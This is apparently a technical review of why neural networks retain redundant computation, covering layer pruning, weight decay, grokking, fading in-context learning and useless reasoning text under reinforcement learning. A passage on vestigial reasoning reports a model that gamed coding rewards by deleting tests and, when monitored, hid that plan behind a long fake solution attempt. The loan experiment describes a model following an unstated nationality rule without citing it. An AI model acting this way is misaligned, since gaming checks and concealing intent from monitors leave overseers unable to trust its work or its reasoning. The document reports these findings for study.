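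### A race that leaves many neurons small

Redundant neurons also arise earlier, while the loss is still falling. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studied networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, trained to sort inputs into two classes. At first the neurons are small and point in random directions. Gradient descent turns them towards a few shared directions useful for the task, and the neurons that started closest to these directions grow exponentially faster than the rest.

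Suppose two neurons start with a strength of 0.001 and grow exponentially, the better aligned one at twice the rate of the other. By the time the first reaches a strength of 1, it has grown by a factor of 1,000, and the second has grown by a factor of the square root of 1,000, to about 0.03. The first neuron has now corrected most of the error, so the slopes shrink and the second stops growing. It stays in the network at about 3% of the first neuron's strength.

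This helps explain why developers can often delete a large share of a network's weights after training, which is known as pruning. Pinson argues that they can remove the neurons that stayed small and merge the ones that ended up pointing in the same direction. Gradient descent has concentrated the useful computation in fewer neurons, but developers still have to remove the redundant ones. The theory covers simple networks with a single hidden layer, so it is unclear how far it explains pruning in language models.

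### Cutting layers out of language models

Transformers make it easy to test whole layers for redundancy. Each layer reads a running total and adds its result to it, so skipping a layer means adding nothing. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for a run of consecutive layers that hardly changed the direction of the total, and removed the whole run.

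The network's design may be partly responsible for such layers. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises Sun and colleagues' explanation that the running total can grow exponentially with depth in a common type of transformer. A layer that adds something of size 1 to a total of size 100 barely changes what later layers receive, so deeper layers pass their inputs on almost unchanged.

Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on all later layers. Nearly every layer mattered for predicting the next token, but the layers in the second half depended very little on one another's results. They also matched the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. The matching layers were at about the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation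 over more layers instead of adding further steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models that differed in size and training, on tasks of varying difficulty, although some of its measures were unstable.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models to measure how much removing layers harms performance. They grouped the layers in pairs and tried removing every combination of pairs up to a limit. They tested each version once with the layers missing and once after a repair, which replaces each run of removed layers with a single matrix that approximates it as closely as possible, without further training.

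They measured perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best way to remove 8 of its 32 layers without repair raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.7 to 33.6. That is an increase in the loss of 0.90. Converted in the same way, the results for the best choice of eight layers are:

| Model | Share of layers removed | Increase in loss without repair | Increase in loss with repair |
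|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 0.43 | 0.24 |

All of these cuts raise the loss substantially. An increase of 0.90 means that, at a typical position, the model gives the actual next token only about 40% of the probability it did before. Training therefore strongly favours keeping these layers, and pruning results like these don't support the claim that gradient descent preserves large amounts of computation that doesn't affect the loss.

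They do support the idea that the layers are inefficient. Replacing each missing run of layers with a single matrix undoes roughly half of the damage, so a good part of what several layers do together is simple enough for one matrix. But small steps may not lead from the full network to the shorter one, just as they didn't lead the delivery robot to the gate.

Layers can also compensate for each other's removal. If two layers supply the same information and later layers need it only once, removing either one leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it a lot. Su and colleagues found a milder version of this in all four models. Outside a few critical layers, mostly near the start, removing two nearby groups of layers together raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. A test that removes one layer at a time will therefore overestimate how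 many layers a model can do without.

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that the removable layers cluster together in some architectures and are spread over the whole depth in others.

### What a successful cut shows

Reports on pruning often give benchmark scores instead of the loss, and the scores can look much better than the loss. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its layers. In the largest model that Su and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, removing 16 of 64 layers and repairing the gaps lowered the average score on five multiple-choice tests from 72.8% to 66.8%. That is 92% of the original score, but guessing would earn about 35% on these tests, so the pruned model kept only about 84% of the original's advantage over guessing. With 24 layers removed, the model's average score was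 59.8%.

A model can even keep much of its benchmark score after losing most of its ability to predict text. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed 7 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, without repair or retraining, and compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove. When they chose layers by their effect on text prediction, perplexity on web text rose from 8.4 to about 17. When they chose layers by their effect on common-sense questions, the model still answered 62% of such questions correctly, compared with 76% before, but its perplexity rose to 111, an increase in loss of about 2.6.

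Conversely, some middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B have little effect on the prediction of Wikipedia text, so the pruning methods that Su and colleagues based on that text removed them. The pruned models then scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, which is about chance level. Models that instead lost a quarter of their layers from the deeper part scored 67.1% and 68.4%. The middle layers evidently did something important that the Wikipedia sample hardly measured.

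A small sample can also miss computations that matter only on rare inputs. Su and colleagues chose layers using 16 passages of 256 tokens, or 4,096 tokens. If a computation matters for one token in 10,000, there is about a two-in-three chance that a sample of that size contains no such token. The same computation may lower the loss on millions of tokens in training, so gradient descent will have kept it. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a layer is redundant depends on the data and the measure that researchers use to test it. For gradient descent, a layer is loss-neutral only if removing it leaves the loss unchanged on the training data as a whole.

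If a pruned network recovers after retraining, this shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but the removed layers may still have been useful before the cut. Su and colleagues trained some of their pruned models for another 200 steps on web text, and the gaps between good and bad choices of layers shrank. On Qwen3-1.7B, their own choice was then only 1% to 2% better in perplexity than an established method's, because the extra training had adjusted the remaining layers to make up for much of the difference.

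## Weight decay and competition between circuits

Weight decay tends to remove some of the waste that doesn't affect the loss. It steadily shrinks parameters towards zero unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it, so the weights of an unused circuit fade. But a lot of waste adds little or nothing to parameter size.

### How fast unused weights shrink

With weight decay of strength λ and a learning rate of η, plain gradient descent updates a weight like this:

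new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × slope of the loss

If the network doesn't use a weight, the loss gradient for that weight is zero, and each step only multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. AdamW applies the same factor separately from its rescaled gradient, so unused weights shrink in the same way.

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, which are ordinary values for pretraining a language model, an unused weight loses 0.003% per step and halves in about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of it is left. Fine-tuning is usually shorter and uses a lower learning rate. With η = 0.00001 and the same λ, about 99% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps, so weight decay during fine-tuning does very little to remove behaviour that the new data never triggers.

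How much an unused weight shrinks depends on the sum of the learning rates over the run. If the rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over the 100,000 steps, the average rate is half as high and about 22% of the weight remains. The signal through a circuit with several unused weights shrinks faster than any one of them, because their shrinkage multiplies. With three weights at 5% of their original size, the signal falls to about 0.01% of its original strength. After the fine-tuning run, the signal would still be at 97%.

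### What weight decay spares

Weight decay penalizes only parameter size, so it barely penalizes computation that uses tiny weights. It also doesn't penalize extra tokens, since a model can write a long answer and a short one with the same parameters.

Weight decay also leaves shared weights in place. Suppose the circuit that calculates unused weekdays relies on weights that recognise dates, and the network needs those weights for something else. Removing them would increase the loss, so weight decay removes only the weights used solely for the weekday calculation.

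It can also remove computation that isn't waste at all. Suppose a circuit of strength s would ideally have a strength of 1, and falling short adds ½ × c × (1 − s)² to the loss. With plain gradient descent, the balance between the loss and weight decay is at:

- one weight: s = c / (c + λ)
- two equal weights in sequence: s = 1 − λ/c, or zero if c is below λ

With λ = 0.1, a circuit with c = 1 keeps about 90% of its ideal strength whether it has one weight or two. A circuit with c = 0.05 keeps a third of its ideal strength with one weight and none with two, even though it would lower the loss.

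AdamW is less likely to remove such circuits. It turns a small but steady gradient into a step of about η, and with λ = 0.1 such steps can maintain a weight of any size up to 10 against decay. A circuit that helps very slightly can then survive if its gradients are steady enough to stand out from the noise. Only weights with zero gradient are sure to shrink on the schedule above.

### Two copies of the same circuit

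Duplicates are a harder case because each one helps reduce the loss. Suppose two identical circuits have a combined strength of 1, and later layers depend only on the total. Dividing this strength differently between them doesn't change the loss, so the weight decay penalty alone determines which division is best.

The cheapest way to build a strength of s from k weights in sequence is to make them all equal, at the kth root of s. Half the sum of their squares is then:

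penalty = (k/2) × s^(2/k)

| Weights in sequence | One copy does all the work | Two copies do half each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.89 |

When each copy has only one weight, sharing the output between them incurs a smaller penalty than using one copy, so both remain. Weight decay also evens out their weights. Plain gradient descent preserved the difference between the two duplicate neurons' outgoing weights of 1.4 and 0.6. With weight decay, these would drift towards equality if the incoming weights stayed fixed, which makes neither neuron easier to delete.

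With two weights in sequence, the weight decay penalty is the same however the work is divided between copies. This applies to duplicated ReLU neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights can both change, even in a deep network, because the copies share everything before and after them. If SGD noise has merged fifty neurons into identical copies, weight decay therefore does not push the network to drop forty-nine of them.

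With three weights in each copy's chain, a single copy has a lower penalty than two. The penalty is 1.88 when the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.72 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, so once one copy is slightly ahead, small steps eliminate the other. Exactly equal copies have equal slopes, so only noise can separate them. Weight decay therefore reduces duplicates to one copy only if each has its own chain of at least three weights.

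### Grokking and the clean-up phase

Two circuits can also produce the same answers in completely different ways. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, long after it reaches 100% training accuracy, starts to get new examples right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Every update used all of these training pairs, with AdamW at η = 0.001 and a strong weight decay of λ = 1.

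The finished network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and gets the answer from their sum. This works for every pair of numbers because angles wrap around. The network does this at five frequencies, and the results reinforce each other only at the right answer.

Knowing the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track this circuit through training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how well it did without them, and separately removed everything else. Training fell into three phases:

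1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the general circuit grew and the network's training answers came to depend on it, but the loss on new pairs stayed high.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the clean-up phase, the memorising parts disappeared, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the network began to answer new pairs correctly.

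On new pairs, the memorising parts had been producing wrong answers that outweighed the general circuit's output. They were right on the training pairs, so once the general circuit could do the same work, the training loss put little pressure on the network to remove them. Weight decay removed them instead. At these settings it shrinks an unused weight by 0.1% per step, so the 4,600 steps of the clean-up phase reduce the weight to about 1% of its starting size. With the language-model settings above, the same reduction would take about 153,000 steps.

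Even this clean-up was incomplete. Removing everything but the five frequencies from the finished network's output cut its loss by 70%, though only from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. The first layer also encoded a sixth frequency that later parts hardly used. The 26,000 training steps after the clean-up phase would have erased completely unused weights, so the sixth frequency probably still affected the loss slightly.

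### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed that the general circuit wins because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same scores with smaller parameters. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising its scores for the right answers, but this usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Shifting strength towards the more efficient circuit lowers that penalty without raising the loss.

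On this account, grokking depends on three conditions: the network can solve the training examples with either a generalising or a memorising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these are sufficient in a tiny simulation, where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and gradient descent learned only how strongly to use each. When they gave the generalising table half the parameter size of the memorising one and a slow start, its use began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500, and it then replaced the memorising table. When they made the generalising table less efficient instead, its use never grew. When both tables learned equally fast, generalisation came without a delay.

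The theory also explains why generalising circuits should be more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so its parameters must grow with the data set, while the angle method already works for every new pair. There should therefore be a critical data set size below which memorising is more efficient and above which generalising is more efficient.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that at least 95% of the output came from the angle method. Memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach a given score when they had more examples, but generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between random starts, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

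From the critical size, the researchers predicted that a network that had generalised would stop generalising if it was trained further on too little data, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued on a small subset of the same pairs. The general method still gave the right answer for every pair in the subset. Yet when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which this happened, as the theory predicts, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. Many of the nine other tasks they tried showed the same collapse.

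Ungrokking is strong evidence that weight decay can remove a working circuit because another circuit fits the training data with smaller weights. It also shows that the circuit with smaller weights isn't always better for users. When a network only ever sees a few hundred pairs, the general method needs larger weights than memorising them does.

### When the less efficient circuit survives

If two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might keep some of each and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, with 10 random starts at each of 20 data set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 runs clearly showed it at the end, and many more showed it for a time. In one run with 1,532 pairs, accuracy on new pairs rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then jumped to 100%.

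A theorem in the paper's appendix gives the conditions for such mixtures. It assumes that the circuits produce identical scores on the training data and differ only in the size P that their parameters need at a strength of 1. If scaling all of a circuit's parameters by some factor scales its output by that factor to the power κ (kappa), the penalty for a circuit of strength w is proportional to:

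P² × w^(2/κ)

For a chain of weights, κ is simply the number of weights in sequence. If κ is 2 or more, the objective is lowest when every circuit except the most efficient has a strength of zero. If κ is below 2, all of them keep some strength, in proportion to 1/P^(2κ/(2 − κ)). For two circuits with P = 1 and P = 2, the best division is:

| κ | Efficient circuit | Inefficient circuit |
|---|---|---|
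| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 (the value in the simulation) | 89% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 0% |

Duplicate circuits are the special case in which P is equal. If each copy has one weight, they share the work evenly. With two weights each, every split between exact copies has the same weight penalty, but if one circuit is even slightly more efficient, the penalty is lowest when it does all the work. With three, splitting the work has a higher penalty than leaving it all to one circuit, even when the copies are exact.

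The theorem locates the lowest point of the objective, but gradient descent may not reach it. Suppose both circuits have three weights in sequence, and the inefficient one (P = 2) has settled where the loss and weight decay balance. The efficient one (P = 1) then grows only if it already has more than 1/64 of the inefficient one's strength. If it is weaker, weight decay shrinks it faster than the loss builds it up. With two weights in sequence, the efficient circuit can grow from any strength above zero.

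Varma and colleagues' own networks also depended on their history. After ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 training pairs, networks had an accuracy of about 70% on new pairs, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 training pairs to reach the same accuracy. On small data sets, networks that started out generalising always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So some of the randomly started networks had settled on a solution with a higher training loss than necessary, and weight decay didn't move them to a better one.

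The mixtures also don't quite fit the theorem. A signal in these transformers passes through more than two layers of weights, so κ should be above 2 and only one circuit should survive. The real circuits share some weights and don't produce identical scores, which may be why both can survive. The theorem predicts which circuit weight decay favours better than it predicts how much of the weaker one remains.

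### Grokking without weight decay

Experimenters disagree about the role of weight decay in grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other regularisation (a deliberate restraint on what a network learns). But Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that rounding errors often stopped such networks from grokking.

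Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon point largely in this direction. Converting scores to probabilities involves adding up their exponentials, and in the usual 32-bit format, adding a term about ten million times smaller than the total leaves the total unchanged. When the right answer leads by around 17 points, the other terms are lost to rounding, the loss becomes exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the network to strengthen the right answer. Networks that used a more precise format kept improving for longer.

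They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks with two hidden layers grokked on modular addition without any weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. In another test, they removed the part of each update that merely rescales the weights. One network reached 100% accuracy on new examples within 400 steps, without a long period of memorisation first. They think weight decay helps mainly by limiting the useless growth of the scores.

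Other papers also find that grokking doesn't require weights to shrink. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the weights grew steadily, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists two earlier counterexamples, one on modular addition and one on images of handwritten digits.

These results refute the claim that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights. They are weaker evidence against the claim that generalising circuits are more efficient, because efficiency is the size of the scores relative to the size of the weights, and both can grow together. Varma and colleagues already knew of grokking without weight decay and called their explanation incomplete. They suspected that gradient descent has an implicit bias that favours the same circuits and adds to the effect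 of weight decay.

A network can start to generalise because its memorising circuit has disappeared, or because its general circuit has grown strong enough to override the memorising one. If all the weights are growing, we can't tell from accuracy on new examples which has happened. So grokking without weight decay doesn't show that gradient descent removes the memorising circuit by itself.

Recent experiments with weight decay fit the original picture better. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks of the same design grokked when the overall size of their weights had fallen to a particular value. With weight decay set to λ = 3, this value was about 49 at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, although the time taken to reach it differed sevenfold. The value rose to 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. Similarly, *A Systematic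 Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that typical weight size at grokking varied by only about 15% across five networks of equal width.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on waste. It compared methods of training networks on modular addition. Some networks grokked, while others fitted the training data but stayed near zero accuracy on new pairs for 15,000 epochs. The amount of weight left in directions that don't affect the training outputs separated the two groups, with no overlap across nine configurations. Weight decay removes weight from these directions under ordinary gradients, but some other learning rules keep putting it back. Sign-SGD was one of the methods that failed. It changes every weight by the same amount at each step, which would explain how it can maintain weights that contribute almost nothing.

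Redundancy can persist in networks that do generalise. The same paper compares two circuits for addition modulo 31, one concentrated and one spread out. Researchers could delete 23 neurons from the concentrated circuit before accuracy fell to 90%, and 61 from the spread-out one. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still explains grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency. That seems reasonable for networks with weight decay, but the explanation is much less certain for language models. Varma and colleagues point out that language models contain many circuits for different parts of the task, not two clear rivals, and that these circuits compete for more than parameter size.

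### In-context learning that fades

Competition can also remove an ability that people want. In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its input to solve a task, without any change to its parameters. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on a task with two possible solutions. Each input had eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth that was unlabelled. Three of the eight were of the same type as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 character types kept its own label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the label for every type.

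To tell the strategies apart, the researchers tested the models on inputs with randomly reassigned labels, so that memorised labels didn't help. Accuracy on these inputs rose and then fell back as training continued for up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before this accuracy peaked.

Without weight decay, training removed a strategy that worked. Matching may have given a slightly higher loss, since a transformer's attention never picks out a match perfectly, and that small disadvantage could decide the outcome over millions of steps. With a suitable penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning no longer faded within the time they tested, and the memorised labels faded a little instead. This suggests that matching needs smaller parameters than storing 1,600 labels, and Varma and colleagues proposed circuit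 efficiency as the explanation. Too strong a penalty made in-context learning fade again.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller version with two layers, two labelled examples per input and 12,800 character types. The strategy that took over combined memory with context. The model used the memorised link between a character and its label to pick the right label from the input, and failed if that label wasn't there. When the researchers made one of the examples the same image as the character to be labelled, matching worked as well as the other strategy and in-context learning persisted.

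The two strategies also shared parts. In-context learning needs the first layer to attach each image to the label after it, and the second layer to find the matching image and copy its label. During the changeover, the first layer changed its role while the second layer stayed nearly the same. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model barely changed their behaviour. Gradient descent had reused most of the old circuit instead of deleting it.

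That reuse seems to have left some waste. A single-layer model can learn the final strategy, so the first layer isn't necessary, yet the trained model relied on it heavily. When the researchers cut the first layer's contribution to what the second layer copies, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the first layer would therefore have raised the loss.

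## Reasoning text that a model does not need

Weight decay does not penalize the text a model writes, so in reinforcement learning any pressure to remove useless text has to come from the reward. Whether that text survives depends on how the training algorithm divides credit for an answer among the tokens before it.

### Credit for every token

Suppose a model sometimes opens its reasoning with a filler passage, such as a remark that the question is interesting. Its raw score for writing the passage, called a logit, is z, which gives the passage a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each response changes the logit by the learning rate times:

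- if the response contains the passage: (reward − average reward) × (1 − p)
- if it doesn't: −(reward − average reward) × p

Say that the model gets half of its answers right, for a reward of 1, and writes the passage half of the time. A correct response with the passage then pushes the logit up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the passage had nothing to do with the answer. A wrong response with the passage pushes it down by the same amount. Over many responses, the average push is:

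p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the passage − average reward without it)

This is zero for any p if the passage doesn't affect the reward. So although the algorithm reinforces every token of a successful response, on average it neither favours nor removes useless tokens. A model that learned to produce them from human writing will tend to keep doing so.

The individual pushes don't cancel exactly in a finite run, so p also drifts at random. The drift slows as p approaches 0 or 1, because almost all responses are then alike and the algorithm has little to compare. A useless passage can therefore disappear or become a fixed habit by chance.

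Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a more systematic way for useless text to persist. Early in training, a model may answer more reliably when it spells out the right consideration, so training reinforces that text. Later, the model learns to reach the same answer within a single forward pass. Responses with and without the text then earn the same reward, so the text stays about as common as it was when it stopped affecting the answer. Biddulph calls such text vestigial, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

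He also argues that training reinforces text that merely correlates with reward, but this needs some qualification. Given the same question and the same text so far, the model picks its next token at random according to its probabilities, which works like a randomised experiment. A token that doesn't change the chance of a reward is therefore not reinforced on average. But a habit can spread from places where it helps to places where it doesn't, because the model's behaviour in both depends on the same parameters. For instance, a model that gets more hard problems right by checking its arithmetic may start to check 2 + 2 as well.

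Biddulph applies his idea to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could earn the reward for programming tasks by deleting the tests for its code. When only the outcome counted, the model briefly wrote that it would delete the tests, and did so. When a monitor also penalised it for stating this plan, it wrote a long apparent attempt to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that the long attempt dates from a stage of training when the model tried to solve each problem before giving up, and that the model couldn't learn to announce the deletion at once because the monitor penalised every announcement. One could check this by looking at how the text changed during training.

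### The effect of a price per token

Now suppose a length penalty makes the filler passage cost 0.01. The average push on the logit becomes −0.01 × p × (1 − p), which is weakest when the habit is most entrenched:

| Probability of the passage | Average downward push | Typical random push from one response | Responses needed for the penalty to match the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
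| 90% | 0.0009 | 0.15 | 28,000 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 250,000 |

As before, the random pushes come from right and wrong answers. With a learning rate of 1 for this logit and enough responses per step to average out the noise, the probability that the model writes the passage takes about 9,500 steps to fall from 99% to 90%, about 2,700 more to reach 10%, and another 9,500 to reach 1%. Removal is slow at the start because the model rarely omits the passage, and at the end because it rarely writes it.

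Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. If the passage has a 99% chance of appearing in each response, all the responses in a group of eight contain it 92% of the time. Comparing those responses can't show how much the passage lowers the reward.

When one response leaves the passage out, GRPO can reinforce it much more strongly than the table suggests. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the response without the passage scores about 2.6 standard deviations above average. It would get the same score if the passage reduced the reward by 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Even a tiny length penalty can therefore have a large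 effect on questions that a model always gets right. On questions where some of the answers are wrong, the penalty has little effect because the differences in reward for correctness are much larger.

Another step in the original version of GRPO can favour long responses when the answer is wrong. It divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response. If a wrong response scores −0.5, each token receives −0.001 when the response has 500 tokens, but only −0.0001 when it has 5,000. Among correct responses, the same division favours shorter ones, because each token receives more credit.

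These two effects cancel on average when filler is unrelated to whether the answer is right, but not if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, since it can then learn to add filler only in those cases. Dividing every response by the same fixed number avoids the problem.

### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main evidence comes from a model that processes loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject applicants based on their age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The hidden rule behind the reward was to approve all Canadians and reject all Americans. A correct decision earned up to 2 points. The model could also earn up to half a point for using the required format, which included a reasoning section, so including that section raised the reward slightly, but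 making it longer did not.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when summarising the application, and never gave it as a reason. Instead, it assessed the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. When a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, the model called this a minor concern if he was Canadian and a sign of high risk if he was American.

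Biddulph predicted that the trained model would decide much the same way without writing any reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing each response to begin with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule fell to 73.6% under the original instructions, and to 81.3% under instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. About half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would have given about 50%. Without writing its reasoning first, the model kept between half and two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

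Biddulph thinks the remaining gap comes from the unfamiliar format, because the model always wrote its reasoning first during training. Changing the instructions alone made a difference of almost eight points, so the format does matter. But the reasoning text may also have influenced the recommendations, and another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that it did. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and let the model choose again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had decided directly from nationality and ignored its text, nearly all would have changed.

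The two tests are compatible because nationality apparently influenced the decision both directly and through the tone of the reasoning. Nationality and tone always agreed in training, so the model never had to learn which to follow when they conflicted. Similarly, when two layers supply the same information, a network can lose either one but not both. The loan model didn't need most of its reasoning, but it did use it. Since that text could still determine the answer, "vestigial" is too strong a word for it.

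Arditi and colleagues tried other rules, based on attributes such as gender, education or net income. Training made the model cite an attribute more often if citing it was correlated with correct answers at the start, and less often if it was correlated with wrong ones. The changes were mostly small. If the rule is to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn, a model that discusses income will at first conclude that a high income is good, and get the answer wrong. Training then favours responses that play down income or dwell on the applicant's master's degree. This text helps at first, because it keeps the model from reasoning its way to the wrong answer. It stops helping once the model knows the rule, so Biddulph's claim that it doesn't help the model is true only from then on.

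One commenter on the essay expected that training that rewarded only outcomes and included a strong length penalty would remove most tokens that don't help, at least on inputs similar to those in training. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem, and thought that the loan model would end up writing no reasoning at all. The arithmetic supports both predictions, provided that the model leaves the text out often enough during training for leaving it out to be reinforced.

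### Chains of thought that nobody can read

Some models drift into reasoning text that makes no sense to a human reader. In November 2025, a researcher gave 14 models a set of graduate-level science questions and had another model grade how legible their reasoning was. Of the ten reasoning models in the set, all except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages, with stray foreign words and broken sentences, before returning to normal language for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, almost never did this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The text tended to become less legible as the reasoning went on, and harder questions led to more illegible text.

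There are at least three explanations:

- Training was unstable and left meaningless noise in the model's output.
- The odd tokens are vestigial in a weaker sense. They carry no meaning, but they give the model further forward passes or prompt its next useful step.
- The model has developed a compressed code that works better for it than ordinary language.

To test whether the illegible text mattered, the researcher cut off the reasoning of one model, QwQ, where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, which is evidence that the illegible text was not just noise. But when QwQ answered each question 100 times, its more legible responses were correct about as often as its less legible ones (the average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.06). That is evidence against the illegible text being a better code for reasoning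 than legible text.

The cut is a crude test, however, because sensible steps often continue among the nonsense. If a model works out 72 + 86 between two strings of random words, removing everything after the first string also removes the sum. The researcher got similar results with passages of 500 characters instead of 5,000, but both versions have this flaw because they discard everything after the cut. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a better design, suggested by Fabien Roger. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the original responses and another on the same responses with the gibberish deleted, then compare their accuracy. This would separate the value of the gibberish from the effect of an unfamiliar format.

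The same essay reports attempts to produce illegible reasoning on purpose in small models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One method was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for randomness, several runs kept or improved their accuracy on school mathematics while their responses filled with fragments of code and foreign words. The calculation between these fragments remained readable. The models seemed to have learned to work around the gibberish, which suggests that they did not need it.

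Another method reversed the sign of the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that normally keeps a model's token probabilities close to those it had before training. The models then received more reward for moving away from their old probabilities. Many responses contained a correct, readable solution followed by hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. The marks didn't help solve the problem, but they raised the reward, so training favoured them. At a low temperature of 0.3, responses often stayed fully readable despite the same incentive, perhaps because the models rarely produced unusual text.

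One commenter reported a similar effect from a length penalty while training a small model to forecast events. The model had begun to write less and less, so he penalised responses that strayed too far from 1,000 tokens. The model then padded its responses with fluent nonsense. It wrote normal text when he changed the target to about 600 tokens and allowed a wider margin.

### When the content of the reasoning doesn't matter

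A reasoning text can be readable and still have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained models with 500 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each model wrote out a search before giving the path. The search was in the format of A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal.

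Models trained on correct searches did much better than models trained only on solutions, but they often reached a correct path after an invalid search. Other models trained on examples that paired each maze with a search from a different maze. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct searches, and better on types of maze that they hadn't trained on.

Further training with GRPO raised the share of correct paths, but it didn't reliably make the searches more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports the same result for the models with swapped searches, whose paths improved while their searches remained almost entirely invalid. This is to be expected, since the reward checks only the path. Search length also had little to do with how hard the maze was.

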